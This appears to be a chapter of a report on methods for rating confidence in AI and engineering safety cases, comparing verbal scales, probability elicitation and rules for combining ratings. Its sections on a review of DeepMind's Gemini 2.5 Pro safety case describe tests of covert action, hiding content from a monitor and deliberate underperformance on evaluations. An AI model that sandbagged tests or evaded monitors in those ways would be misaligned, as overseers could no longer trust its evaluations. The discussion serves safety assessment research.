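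### Combining the ratings

Assessors rate the facts, the assumptions and the reasoning that links them to each claim. A program then calculates a rating for every claim further up. It first converts the words into numbers, with the four verdicts and the six confidence levels each evenly spaced from 1 to 0. "With high confidence tolerable" becomes 0.6 for confidence and two-thirds for the verdict. Multiplying these gives a belief of 0.4. Disbelief is 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 is uncertainty. At the end, the program converts the result back into the nearest words.

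The calculation depends on how the premises support the claim. Two independent arguments for the same claim reinforce each other, so two ratings of "with high confidence acceptable" produce "with very high confidence acceptable". If every premise is necessary, the program multiplies the beliefs, and one firmly rejected premise is enough to reject the claim. If each premise covers a different part of the claim, the program takes a weighted average. In a fourth kind of argument, a failed premise leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't count against it. For example, a device that fails to comply with the directive may still give accurate readings.

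The choice between these rules can decide the outcome. Suppose a developer claims to have controlled 20 equally important hazards, and the evidence fully supports this for 19 but proves that the last is uncontrolled. With the weighted average, belief in the claim is 0.95, and the program reports "for sure acceptable". With the rule that treats every premise as necessary, it reports "for sure rejectable". Cyra and Górski leave the choice of rule and the weights to the developer of the argument, so a reviewer needs to check both before rating anything.

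Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined Cyra and Górski's method and eleven others for NASA. They found that nine of the twelve gave implausible results in some examples. Cyra and Górski's method could hide counter-evidence or missing evidence, and its results could depend on how broadly engineers happened to define each hazard.

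Translating the numbers back into words can also mislead. Cyra and Górski write that two equally confident arguments for opposite verdicts cancel out and leave "lack of confidence". With evenly spaced values, their formula gives this result only if both arguments are rated "for sure". Two opposing arguments at "high confidence" leave belief and disbelief at 0.24 each. The nearest confidence level is "low", and the verdict falls exactly between "tolerable" and "opposable".

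### The experiment with students

Cyra and Górski had no evidence that the words were evenly spaced, so they ran an experiment to find better values. They recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology who had attended a two-hour lecture on arguments of this kind. They divided the students into three groups and assigned each group one way of combining premises.

Each student received five short arguments. For each argument, the researchers supplied ten randomly chosen sets of ratings for the items supporting the conclusion, and the student rated the conclusion for each set, making 50 ratings in all. The researchers then had each student repeat ten of the ratings, chosen at random, to check the student's consistency.

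The researchers discarded some questionnaires because one student had cheated on the repeated questions and others had left answers out or given answers that seemed unreasonable, such as confidently accepting a conclusion after confidently rejecting its premises. They analyzed the remaining 24.

| How the premises support the claim | Students | Own repeat, confidence | Own repeat, verdict | Formula, confidence | Formula, verdict |
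|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent arguments | 8 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Complementary parts | 10 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| All premises necessary | 6 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The figures are typical differences between answers, where 1 is the distance between neighbouring grades. They are root-mean-square values, which give extra weight to large differences. The "own repeat" columns compare a student's first and second answers to the same question. The "formula" columns compare the students' answers with the calculated ones.

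When students answered the same question again, their confidence ratings typically moved by about one level, for example from "with high confidence" to the level above or below. Verdicts were steadier in two of the three groups. If every change was a whole number of grades, at most 38% of the repeated verdicts changed in the group with complementary premises, and at most 76% in the group with necessary premises.

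The formulas matched the students' answers about as closely as the students matched their own earlier ones. Cyra and Górski consider this the best result possible with their data. Graydon and Holloway call it encouraging but object that the researchers used the same data to set the values of the words and to test the formulas. They also doubt that a few students and a few short arguments can represent experienced assessors and real cases. The formulas may have matched the students' answers because both were wrong in the same way. Discarding the unreasonable answers probably also made the results look better.

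The experiment also leaves out much of a reviewer's work. The researchers supplied the ratings of the premises, so the students didn't have to read a test report and decide what rating it deserved. The results describe how people combine ratings. The reported figures don't include how much ratings varied between students.

### Words with a range

Giving each word a single number implies more precision than reviewers have. Certus, a small programming language for recording confidence in assurance cases, gives each word a range instead (Diemert and Weber, 2025). Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and in the paper's main example any value from 0.6 to 0.8 counts fully as "high". Values from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9 count partly, and all others don't count. Certus comes with seven of these graded ranges, called fuzzy sets, from "zero" to "certain", and users can define more.

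Ranges help the practitioners who find it hard to decide whether a figure such as 0.82 is enough. Diemert and Weber also worry that non-experts will read 0.93 confidence as a 7% chance of system failure. A word is less likely to be misread this way. Published ranges would also make it easier to check arguments like Anthropic's, in which several "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" claims support a "very unlikely" one. But a definition only helps if reviewers know and apply it, and a reviewer who has always used "high" for anything above 0.9 may keep doing so.

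Certus users also write out the rule for combining grades. In one example, two pieces of evidence support a claim. If either piece is "very low", the claim is "very low". Otherwise, if either is "low", the claim is "low". If neither condition applies and the first piece is "medium", the claim is "medium". In all other cases it is "high". So if the first piece is "high" and the second is "medium", the claim is "high", because the rule treats the first piece as more important. A reviewer can read this rule and object to it, which is harder to do with a formula.

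Certus also has a shortcut that scores the seven words from 0 to 6 and averages them. "Medium" scores 3 and "very low" scores 1, so they average to 2, which is "low". Cooper and Harper warned against this arithmetic on an ordinal scale. Averaging can also hide a failure, since "certain" and "zero" average to "medium". Diemert and Weber demonstrate Certus on part of a case from the car industry, which shows that the language can express such an argument, but not that reviewers who use it agree more often.

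### Doubts that remain open

A reviewer can grade the evidence highly and still have an unanswered objection to the case. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and assessing assurance cases. Its users consider how well the argument and evidence support the claim, what doubts have been raised and how they were resolved, and any residual doubts.

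Another approach is to count resolved doubts, or "defeaters". Diemert and colleagues describe a measure, proposed by Goodenough and others, that gives the number of resolved defeaters beside the total, so 18|20 means that the developer has resolved 18 out of 20. Two reviewers with the same list should get nearly the same score, which is an advantage over a verbal grade. But the measure doesn't specify how much each resolved defeater should increase confidence.

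In their 2026 review of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already named. One is that the human results used for comparison are few and noisy. Another is that the model may have deliberately underperformed, which could invalidate the tests of both stealth and situational awareness. Each counts as one defeater, although the second could do far more damage to the case. DeepMind expected its case to hold in the near future despite the ten defeaters it had named, but it did not estimate the risks they posed or explain why those risks were acceptable.

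### Five grades for DeepMind's evidence

Barrett and colleagues graded the test evidence for six claims on a five-category scale: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. For each claim, the reviewers considered whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

| Ability | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
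| Stealth | The test tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| Stealth | The model does worse than humans on the tasks | Moderate |
| Stealth | The model lacks stealth at the level of the most skilled humans | Weak |
| Situational awareness | A model that fails the tasks lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Situational awareness | The model fails the tasks | Moderate |
| Situational awareness | The model lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

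In both branches, the evidence gives moderate support to a narrow claim about the tests and weak support to the claim that matters in deployment. The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests particularly informative. One requires the model to do something covert and then remove the traces, and the other requires it to phrase prohibited content so that an active monitor misses it. A model with exceptional stealth should have done better on both. A long strategic task was less informative, because a model could fail it through poor planning. The tests mainly examined the model by itself, while a deployed model may have tools, memory and software that strings its actions together.

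Nine of the eleven awareness tests require the model to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted these nine as roughly one test, which leaves about three distinct tests. Most of the tests also take place in a single session, so they can't detect awareness that a model builds up over several sessions.

The first claim in each branch of the table is about the tasks, and only the stealth claim is graded "moderate". This doesn't necessarily show that the stealth tasks were better chosen than the awareness tasks, because the two claims are worded differently. The stealth claim is only that the tasks reflect the relevant ability, while the awareness claim is that failing the tasks shows the ability is absent, which is much harder to support. If DeepMind had worded the claims alike, the grades might have been the same.

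The scale also has three grades for evidence that supports a claim and only one for evidence against it. In an appendix, the reviewers write that two of the stealth tests provide weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. To record this on their own scale, they would have had to use the same grade as for a decisive refutation.

The grades describe how much the evidence should change a reader's opinion, so "weak confirmation" does not mean that a claim is probably false. Someone who already had good reason to think that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked exceptional stealth could find the evidence weak and still be fairly sure of the claim.

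### Why the reviewers gave no numbers

Barrett and colleagues left ratios for the strength of the evidence, such as "three times as likely if the claim is true", out of the main text for three reasons. The probabilities behind the ratios would have been highly subjective. The tests overlapped, so multiplying their ratios would have counted some evidence more than once. Finally, more precise arithmetic would not have settled the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

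The first reason also applies to words. A reviewer who can't justify a ratio of three may find it just as hard to justify "moderate" over "weak", and the reviewers did not define a boundary between the two. But people are less likely to multiply words together. The two team members who did this part of the review found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that the grades were not directly useful. The paper doesn't report how often the two agreed.

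The team also gave no overall confidence rating, because the logic was flawed and defeaters were still open. It recommends that reviewers ask developers which parts of a case they consider weakest, and ideally form their own view before reading the answer so that the developers' opinion doesn't influence it.

### An illustrative decision tree

In a 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues wrote that they knew of no standard guidelines on which confidence assessment methods frontier AI developers should use. The tree below is an invented, untested illustration of how a Cooper-Harper-style scale might work for a safety case. The reviewer answers four questions in order, and the first "no" leaves two ratings to choose from. Higher ratings are better.

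| Question | Ratings left after a "no" |
|---|---|
| Is the claim defined well enough to judge? | 1: nobody outside the company can tell what the claim covers. 2: reviewers can supply the missing definitions |
| Would the conclusion follow if the reviewer accepted the evidence? | 3: the argument needs rebuilding. 4: one added step would repair it |
| Would the conclusion survive every open defeater? | 5: a single defeater could overturn it. 6: only several together could |
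| Do the test results carry over to deployment? | 7: they reveal little about deployment. 8: they cover it in part |
| "Yes" to all four | 9: the developer has recorded and accepted minor doubts. 10: no credible doubt remains |

A strict reviewer of DeepMind's case stops at the first question. The main diagram leaves X and Y unspecified in its claim that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. The abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable", and the text discusses only harm through scheming, a limit that the diagram omits. Barrett and colleagues found a workable threshold for severe harm in other sources, which would support a rating of 2, but they could not find out which teams would use the model or how the company would oversee them, which supports a rating of 1.

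A more lenient reviewer might continue with a repaired claim, for example that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause harm above the reviewers' threshold through scheming when only DeepMind's own researchers use it. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what counts as evidence. If "evidence" means only test results and cited papers, it does not follow, because DeepMind attached its results directly to the claims without arguing why they support them. Adding that argument would repair the case, so the rating is 4. If "evidence" includes the necessity and inability claims, the conclusion follows.

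A reviewer who accepts this second reading then considers the open defeaters. Employees might give the model privileged accounts or internal documents, so it wouldn't need awareness to obtain the information itself. The model might also have hidden its abilities during the tests. Either defeater alone could overturn the conclusion, so the rating is 5.

The last question matters only if DeepMind resolves every defeater that could overturn the conclusion. Even then, the results would come mainly from the model without its deployment software. A reviewer who agreed with Barrett and colleagues that this evidence is weak would answer "no" and choose between 7 and 8.

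Reviewers who agree on all the facts could therefore give the same case a 1, 2, 4 or 5, depending on how strictly they read the first two questions. Test pilots disagreed in a similar way over the abruptly rolling aircraft. The organisers of a review could prevent much of this disagreement by settling the claim's wording and defining what counts as evidence beforehand. They could also have every reviewer answer all four questions, even after a "no", because a reviewer who stops at the first question never records an opinion about the tests. A decision-maker who has all four answers, however, gains little from the rating.

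The ratings also don't form a scale of danger. In the Cooper-Harper tree, failing the first question is the worst possible result, because it means the aircraft is uncontrollable. The questions in this tree instead follow the order in which a reviewer can sensibly work. A vague claim may be true even when a precise one is false, so a case rated 7 doesn't necessarily describe a safer system than a case rated 2. A manager who reads 7 as "70% safe" would be badly wrong, because a 7 means that the tests reveal little about deployment.

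Stopping early can save effort. Barrett and colleagues spent time filling gaps in the published case because they had little contact with DeepMind. They say that with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing information before doing more work.

### Rating a test that someone else ran

The comparison with flight testing has limits. A pilot rates a task they have just flown and a workload they experienced themselves, whereas a safety-case reviewer usually reads about tests that the developer chose, ran and described. Bailey and colleagues advise pilots not to extrapolate beyond the task, but a reviewer has to extrapolate beyond the tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy.

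Reviewers can still grade test results separately from claims about deployment, as Barrett and colleagues did. They rated support for the narrow claims about the tests "moderate" and support for the claims about deployment "weak". Separate grades let a decision-maker see how much support is lost between test and deployment. With a single grade for stealth, a reader could not have told whether the problem was the model's results or the relevance of the tests.

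Two reviewers can read exactly the same report, whereas two pilots never fly exactly the same landing, so reviewers who disagree can go back to the passage that divided them. They can sometimes run tests as well. DeepMind released its evaluations openly, so another team could repeat them on a model it has access to. Flight-test engineers use blind repeats to check pilots' consistency, but this would be hard with reviewers, because someone who has spent weeks on a safety case will recognise it the second time. Cyra and Górski's students, by contrast, could easily forget an answer because they had given 50 similar ones.

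AI models also differ from aircraft in that they may recognise a test and behave differently, which no rating procedure can prevent. DeepMind lists this possibility among its own defeaters. Flight-test engineers can uncover hidden faults by choosing harder tasks, such as an offset landing, but a harder task may not help if a model is deliberately doing badly. A reviewer who extrapolates from such results therefore has to judge whether the model was trying, as well as whether the task was realistic.

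### Choosing the response options

Published scales for rating arguments vary a lot in how many grades they offer. METR uses three grades for clarity and reasoning, Barrett and colleagues use five for evidence, Certus has seven, and Cyra and Górski's two scales allow 21 combinations. Finer grades are useful only if reviewers can use them consistently. In Cyra and Górski's experiment, the same person's confidence rating typically moved by about one level out of six, so a one-level difference between two reviewers may mean nothing. This favors fewer levels, although the student raters were beginners and might become more consistent with practice.

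A scale with fewer grades can hide useful differences. If "weak" and "moderate" had been a single grade, Barrett and colleagues could not have shown the gap between DeepMind's test claims and its deployment claims, which is the most useful finding in their table. A designer can start from the decisions that the ratings will inform, since a company that would do the same thing after a "high" and a "very high" doesn't need both grades.

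A middle option is convenient for reviewers but often hard to interpret. Graydon and Holloway describe a survey in which 21 safety experts watched a presentation on a confidence method and then said whether they agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments of safety evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Those eight may have had mixed feelings or no way of knowing. Graydon and Holloway doubt that the respondents could judge the method's accuracy, and they warn that survey respondents sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want.

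"Mixed or neutral" in the 2026 review has the same problem. Evidence is mixed if one test supports a claim and another contradicts it, and neutral if no test bears on it either way. A developer should investigate the conflict in the first case and run a relevant test in the second. Cyra and Górski avoid the confusion by reserving "lack of confidence" for cases with no evidence and offering no middle verdict when there is some. But an assessor who finds the evidence evenly balanced must then choose "tolerable" or "opposable" without a reason. Two separate options, "the evidence conflicts" and "the evidence is uninformative", would solve both problems but add a grade to the scale.

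Reviewers also need a way to say that they can't judge. A developer may have withheld a document, or a claim about biological weapons may be beyond a software engineer's expertise. If the scale has no option for this, the reviewer may choose a low grade, which looks like criticism of the evidence, or a middle grade, which looks like a considered opinion. Analysts should not convert "can't judge" answers into grades afterwards. METR criticised Anthropic for a similar mistake, counting a missing survey answer as a negative one.

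Reviewers can also use the option to avoid a difficult choice, as pilots can with the half ratings between groups that Cooper and Harper discouraged. Requiring a written reason makes this less tempting and helps the organisers decide whether to ask the developer for the document or find a reviewer who knows the subject.

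## Asking reviewers for probabilities

A reviewer can state confidence as a probability instead of a word. A confidence of 80% in a claim means the reviewer thinks it is as likely to be true as drawing a red ball at random from a bag in which 80 of the 100 balls are red. The number is still a personal judgement, but readers interpret 80% the same way, and analysts can use it in calculations.

Words and numbers can both mislead when used to express confidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example of each. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about its O-ring seals in cold weather but could not quantify them. Managers relied instead on numerical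 risk estimates that took too little account of unknowns.

### How far the evidence moved the reviewer

Suppose a developer claims (C) that its monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day, and offers the monitoring records (E) as evidence. The reviewer's *prior*, P(C), is the probability they gave the claim before seeing the records. Their *posterior*, P(C|E), is the probability they give it afterwards. A high posterior doesn't show that the evidence is strong, because the reviewer may have believed the claim already. Statisticians and philosophers have therefore proposed *confirmation measures*, which compare the posterior with the prior.

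In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues describe two measures of how much evidence E supports a claim C. The Keynes measure is log[P(C|E)/P(C)], and the Eells measure is P(C|E) minus P(C). If the evidence raises one reviewer's probability from 30% to 60%, the Keynes measure is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms, and the Eells measure is 0.30. If it raises a second reviewer's probability from 55% to 60%, the measures are only about 0.09 and 0.05. Both reviewers report 60%, but the evidence changed the second reviewer's probability much less.

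A third measure, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is log[P(E|C)/P(E|not C)]. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The three measures can rank the same evidence differently, as these invented cases show.

| Prior | Posterior | Keynes | Eells | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.69 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
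| 55% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.40 |

In the last row, the evidence removed nine-tenths of the reviewer's doubt, but the Keynes and Eells measures give it very low scores because the prior was already high. Reviewers of safety cases often start from a high prior, so Good's measure is probably the most useful of the three for them.

An example from Bloomfield and Rushby shows why the check matters. A developer tests some software using a procedure that sometimes misjudges whether a result is correct. With the example's illustrative probabilities, the software has a 98.5% chance of being correct before the test and a 99.5% chance after passing it. Nearly all of that final confidence was there before the test, which faulty software would also pass about a third of the time.

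Confirmation measures also help reviewers judge how much a second piece of evidence adds. It adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but expected if the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the developer in the cyberattack example might monitor criminal chat groups and also receive alerts shared by other companies' security teams. Suppose the evidence from the chat groups has made the reviewer 60% confident in the claim, and good results from the shared alerts would be 90% likely if the claim is true. If the reviewer thought such results were 75% likely without knowing whether the claim is true, seeing them should raise the reviewer's confidence to 72%. If the alerts mostly repeat what the chat groups revealed, the 75% might instead be 88%, and confidence would rise only to about 61%.

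In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, reviewers use a confirmation measure to decide whether the evidence is weighty enough, and then use only the posterior in later calculations. Barrett and colleagues point out that the method does not specify a threshold for weighty enough. Practitioners have to set one for each system, so two reviewers could accept different evidence even if they agreed on every probability.

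### Getting a number from a reviewer

Some probabilities are easy to supply. If a developer claims that a model scored below a certain level on a test, and the evidence is a checked record of the score, the reviewer can set the posterior at or close to 100%. It is much harder to judge a claim that the company will take its AI system offline within one day of learning that the safety case no longer holds. The reviewer has to predict whether executives would accept the cost. Barrett and colleagues think such forecasts are among the hardest inputs to obtain, and they experimented with using a panel of language models to estimate them.

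Organisers can borrow techniques from expert elicitation in other fields, such as asking for a range before a best estimate. A reviewer who first says "80%" may anchor on that figure and put a narrow range around it. If the organisers first ask for the lowest and highest values the reviewer could defend, the reviewer has to imagine both the company acting promptly and the company stalling. The answer might be 40% to 90%, with a best estimate of 70%. The range also shows how certain reviewers are of their rating.

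Another technique is a *reference bet*. The organisers ask the reviewer to choose between two ways of winning an imaginary prize: the company shuts the system down in time, or the reviewer draws a red ball from a bag in which 80 of the 100 balls are red. A reviewer who prefers the bag must think that a timely shutdown is less than 80% likely. The organisers then reduce the number of red balls out of 100 until the reviewer has no preference. If that happens at 65 red balls, the reviewer's probability is 65%.

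Bets only work if everyone can agree on what would settle them. A bet on whether the company would act in time if its safety case failed can be settled only if the case does fail, so the organisers have to cancel it otherwise. A claim that a model "lacks basic situational awareness" is harder to bet on, because reviewers might never agree on whether it was true. If a reviewer cannot say what would settle the bet, the claim needs clearer wording before anyone gives it a probability.

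Before they give a number, reviewers can also write down reasons why the claim might be false. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers tend to notice evidence that supports their own case, and recommend a *pre-mortem*, in which people assume the safety case has failed and ask what most likely caused the failure. For the shutdown claim, one answer is that staff followed the emergency procedure in a drill but would not follow it under commercial pressure. A reviewer who has written this down is less likely to accept the drill as proof. But a one-sided list could push the number too low, so organisers should also give reviewers time to consider the reasons in favour.

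These techniques can remove some sources of error, but they cannot give reviewers knowledge they lack. A reviewer who knows nothing about how the company makes decisions will still be guessing, and a careful procedure may make the guess look better founded than it is.

### Combining the numbers

Most safety cases contain too many claims for a reviewer to judge the conclusion in one step. Analysts therefore ask for probabilities at the base of the argument and calculate confidence in each claim above, which engineers call *propagating* confidence. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of a case about cyber misuse. The developer claims that no more than seven days will pass between a new type of attack and the moment the company takes its AI system offline. This rests on three subclaims:

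- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The company takes the system offline within one day of the safety case failing.

Each subclaim has its own evidence and a *side-claim*, a condition that must hold for the evidence to count, such as that a shutdown drill was realistic. Another side-claim is that the three activities follow one another without delay. In total, seven components need a probability.

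Barrett and colleagues calculated overall confidence in two ways. With the *product rule*, analysts multiply the seven probabilities, which assumes the components are independent. With the *sum-of-doubts rule*, they subtract each probability from 100% to get the doubt, then add up the doubts. The chance that at least one component fails can't be greater than this sum, so 100% minus the sum is a lower limit on confidence, however the components are related.

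With Barrett and colleagues' illustrative probabilities, confidence in the seven-day claim was about 20% under the product rule and zero under the sum-of-doubts rule. They then calculated that each component would need about 99.3% confidence for the overall figure to reach 95% under either rule. The sum-of-doubts rule divides 5% of doubt among seven components, or about 0.7% each, and the product rule takes the seventh root of 0.95, which is about 0.993.

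| Confidence in each of seven components | Product rule | Sum-of-doubts rule |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |

Two reviewers might agree that all seven components are very well supported, but one gives each of them 99% and the other gives each 95%. The product rule gives the first reviewer about 93% confidence in the conclusion and the second about 70%. If the company requires 90%, a difference of four percentage points per component decides whether the case passes. Few people can explain why a claim deserves 99% rather than 95%, especially when it concerns what executives will do in an emergency.

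Verbal ratings would make the problem worse if someone had to convert them into numbers. If all seven components are "likely", an analyst who reads "likely" as 90% gets 48% for the conclusion, while one who reads it as 60% gets less than 3%.

Longer arguments need even more confidence in each part. With 500 independent components, each would need about 99.99% confidence for the product to reach 95%. The product rule also penalises thoroughness, since every extra claim that is in any doubt lowers the total. A developer who states an assumption gets a lower figure than one who leaves it out. Under Assurance 2.0, analysts can adjust the results by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that this is subjective and makes assessments harder to reproduce and compare.

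Independence is also doubtful in this example. Barrett and colleagues note that the same staff and budget may support monitoring, updating and shutdown. A budget cut could weaken all three at once, and a well-run company may do all three well. The product rule can therefore understate the chance that everything works.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method

Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed both rules, but by December 2025 they no longer recommended either for general use, because the results were always very low for large arguments and hardly depended on how the argument worked. In their new method, the analyst first decides how the subclaims support the claim above them and then chooses a rule to match. They treat doubt about a claim as a set of possible situations in which it is false. Each subclaim rules out some of these situations, and the calculation depends on how much the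 situations they rule out overlap.

Two *diverse* subclaims support the whole claim by different means. For example, a developer might use both testing and an automatic analysis of the code to show that a program contains no unreachable code. If the reviewer has 95% confidence in the testing and 90% in the analysis, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Multiplying them leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. This assumes that the two methods fail independently. If they overlap completely, so that the analysis finds nothing the testing misses, the analyst takes the higher confidence, 95%.

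*Partitioned* subclaims each cover a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard, and the analyst takes a weighted average of the reviewer's confidence in them. Suppose one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30% and everything else for 10%. If the reviewer's confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%.

Each *cumulative* subclaim depends on the ones before it. Bloomfield and Rushby use Barrett and colleagues' example, in which staff can't respond to an attack that nobody has detected. The reviewer has to estimate the chance of detection, of a timely update given detection, and of a timely shutdown given both. Confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% multiply to about 22%. The product rule uses the same multiplication, but this method doesn't assume independence because the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps. It therefore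 explains the low figure for this argument but doesn't raise it.

As in Cyra and Górski's method, the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the results for three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, but all are necessary | Add the doubts | 55% |
| Independent, and all are necessary | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
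| Each depends on the ones before | Multiply 90% by conditional confidences of 89% and 95% | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part | Average with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Each supports the whole claim, with complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim by independent means | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Two reviewers who agree on every input could therefore report 55% and 99.7%. Organisers should get reviewers to agree on how the subclaims relate before asking for any probabilities, or at least record which rule each reviewer chose.

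When relationships are too complicated for any of these rules, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram in which arrows show which probabilities depend on which others, with software to do the arithmetic. They used one for the software test described above, where a mistake in the specification can make both the software and the test procedure wrong. In this network, the chance that faulty software passes falls from 33% to 13% if the developer requires a specification that is easy to test. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they made up the inputs, and they consider the relationships more informative than the values.

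The new method can also produce odd results. After combining the testing and the code analysis, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by the reviewer's confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. If that confidence is 90%, the final figure is just under 90%, even though the testing alone justified 95%. Adding the code analysis should not have lowered the result, because the testing is as good as before even if the two methods turn out not to be independent. The multiplication in effect assumes that without independence, neither method supports the claim at all.

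### Graydon and Holloway's objection

In their NASA study, Graydon and Holloway don't claim to have found a flaw in probability theory. They argue from five premises:

1. Anyone who proposes a method for deciding whether a critical system is safe enough to use has to show that its results can be trusted.
2. Most proponents offered only a worked example with a plausible answer. A single plausible answer can't show that a method works in general. An appeal to the mathematics behind it doesn't help either, unless the mathematics guarantees accurate results.
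3. A single implausible answer does show that a method can't be trusted in every case.
4. Nine of the twelve methods gave implausible answers. Graydon and Holloway reused the proponents' own examples and weights where possible, so that nobody could say they had applied the methods wrongly. For the other three, they had no suitable example to work from.
5. Numbers look precise, so decision-makers may trust them more than words, even if nobody knows whether the numbers are any better.

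They conclude that nobody should base a decision about a critical system on these methods without much stronger evidence that they work.

One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples uses a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues. The network models the argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B, which is convincing only if there are no other important hazards. Zhao and colleagues put 85% confidence in the completeness of the hazard list and calculated 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Changing only the confidence in the list, Graydon and Holloway found that raising it to 99.9% increased confidence in safety to 90.0%. Lowering it to 0.1%, which means being almost certain that the developers had missed an important hazard, reduced confidence in safety only to 86.4%.

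The cause is a table in the network that specifies how an incomplete list affects the argument. Even in the worst case, the table gives the premises an 80% chance of being adequate. Zhao and colleagues called these values "very arbitrary" and said experts should discuss them in practice. But a decision-maker who saw only the final figure would not know it depended on these values.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a method could fail in unusual cases and still be more accurate than the alternatives. To show that a method is more accurate, researchers would have to study how well typical analysts do with typical arguments. They also point out that no one has trustworthy data on how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim, so even a perfect formula would have doubtful inputs.

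### Numbers only for sound arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their calculations come last, after reviewers have checked that the conclusion follows from the subclaims, that the evidence supports each subclaim, and that the developer has resolved every serious defeater. If a reviewer almost completely distrusts the hazard list, the argument has already failed and nobody should calculate anything. Their formula would also give more sensible figures, since it multiplies confidence in the subclaims (here 90%) by confidence in the list. The result is 76.5% if confidence in the list is 85%, and about 0.1% if it is 0.1%.

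This answers the extreme counterexamples well but moderate cases less well. Suppose the reviewer in the example with 20 equally important hazards has 95% confidence in 19 of the subclaims and 70% in the last. A reviewer might well accept the last subclaim as true, so the argument passes the logical check. The weighted average is then nearly 94%, which hides the weak point from anyone who sees only the average. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the individual figures would draw attention to it, which is true if the decision-maker receives them.

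Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to another counterexample is less convincing. If a reviewer is 95% confident that one hazard is under control and 50% confident about another, the simple average is 72.5%. If the developer splits the first hazard into ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although the system is the same. They call the example contrived and expect that confidence in each smaller hazard would be lower. Their own method already offers a better solution, which is to divide the original hazard's weight among the smaller ones. The weighted average then stays at 72.5%, however many there are.

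The reply also does not refute the first two premises. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked examples, not with a trial in which reviewers used it on real cases. And the logical check is a human judgement, so reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is sound enough for a calculation. For instance, a more lenient team than Barrett and colleagues might have calculated a figure for DeepMind's case.

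### Numbers for finding weak points

A more modest use of the figures is to compare parts of an argument, or two versions of it, and ignore the total. In the cyber misuse example, better evidence might raise confidence in detection from 48% to 64%, which would lift the result for the three subclaims from 22% to 29%. Raising confidence in the safety-case update from 81% to 90% would lift it only to 24%. If the two improvements take the same effort, the developer should work on detection first. This conclusion holds even if the reviewer is somewhat too optimistic about everything, but not if the errors differ from claim to claim, for example because the reviewer understands monitoring well but is guessing about updates.

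Barrett and colleagues chose Assurance 2.0 partly because they hoped for such comparisons. They found credible figures hard to obtain but thought that the work of producing them could improve a safety case. A reviewer who has to put a number on the shutdown claim must ask who would make the decision and what it would cost, and the answers are useful even if nobody uses the number.

Some decisions need an absolute figure. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a calculation that combines the risk if the safety argument is correct with the risk if it is wrong, weighted by how likely each case is. In an invented example, suppose the chance of disaster is one in a million if the argument is correct and one in a thousand if it is wrong. At 95% confidence in the argument, the overall chance is about 1 in 20,000. At 99%, it is about 1 in 91,000. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the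 argument is wrong, so the reviewer's confidence matters far more than the developer's estimate of one in a million. But the result depends on the accuracy of the confidence figure, and someone must also estimate how dangerous the system would be if the argument failed.

Graydon and Holloway propose three tests that could show whether such figures should influence a decision. First, higher confidence should go with fewer accidents across many systems, although this is hard to check because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. Second, different but equally acceptable arguments for the same system should receive similar figures. Third, reviewers who apply the same method to the same argument should get similar results. Graydon and Holloway argue that a method that fails this third test is not measuring confidence.

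## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Graydon and Holloway want proof that reviewers who apply the same method to the same argument get similar results. The obvious measure is the percentage of claims that two reviewers grade the same, but it can be high even if the reviewers have learned nothing from the case.

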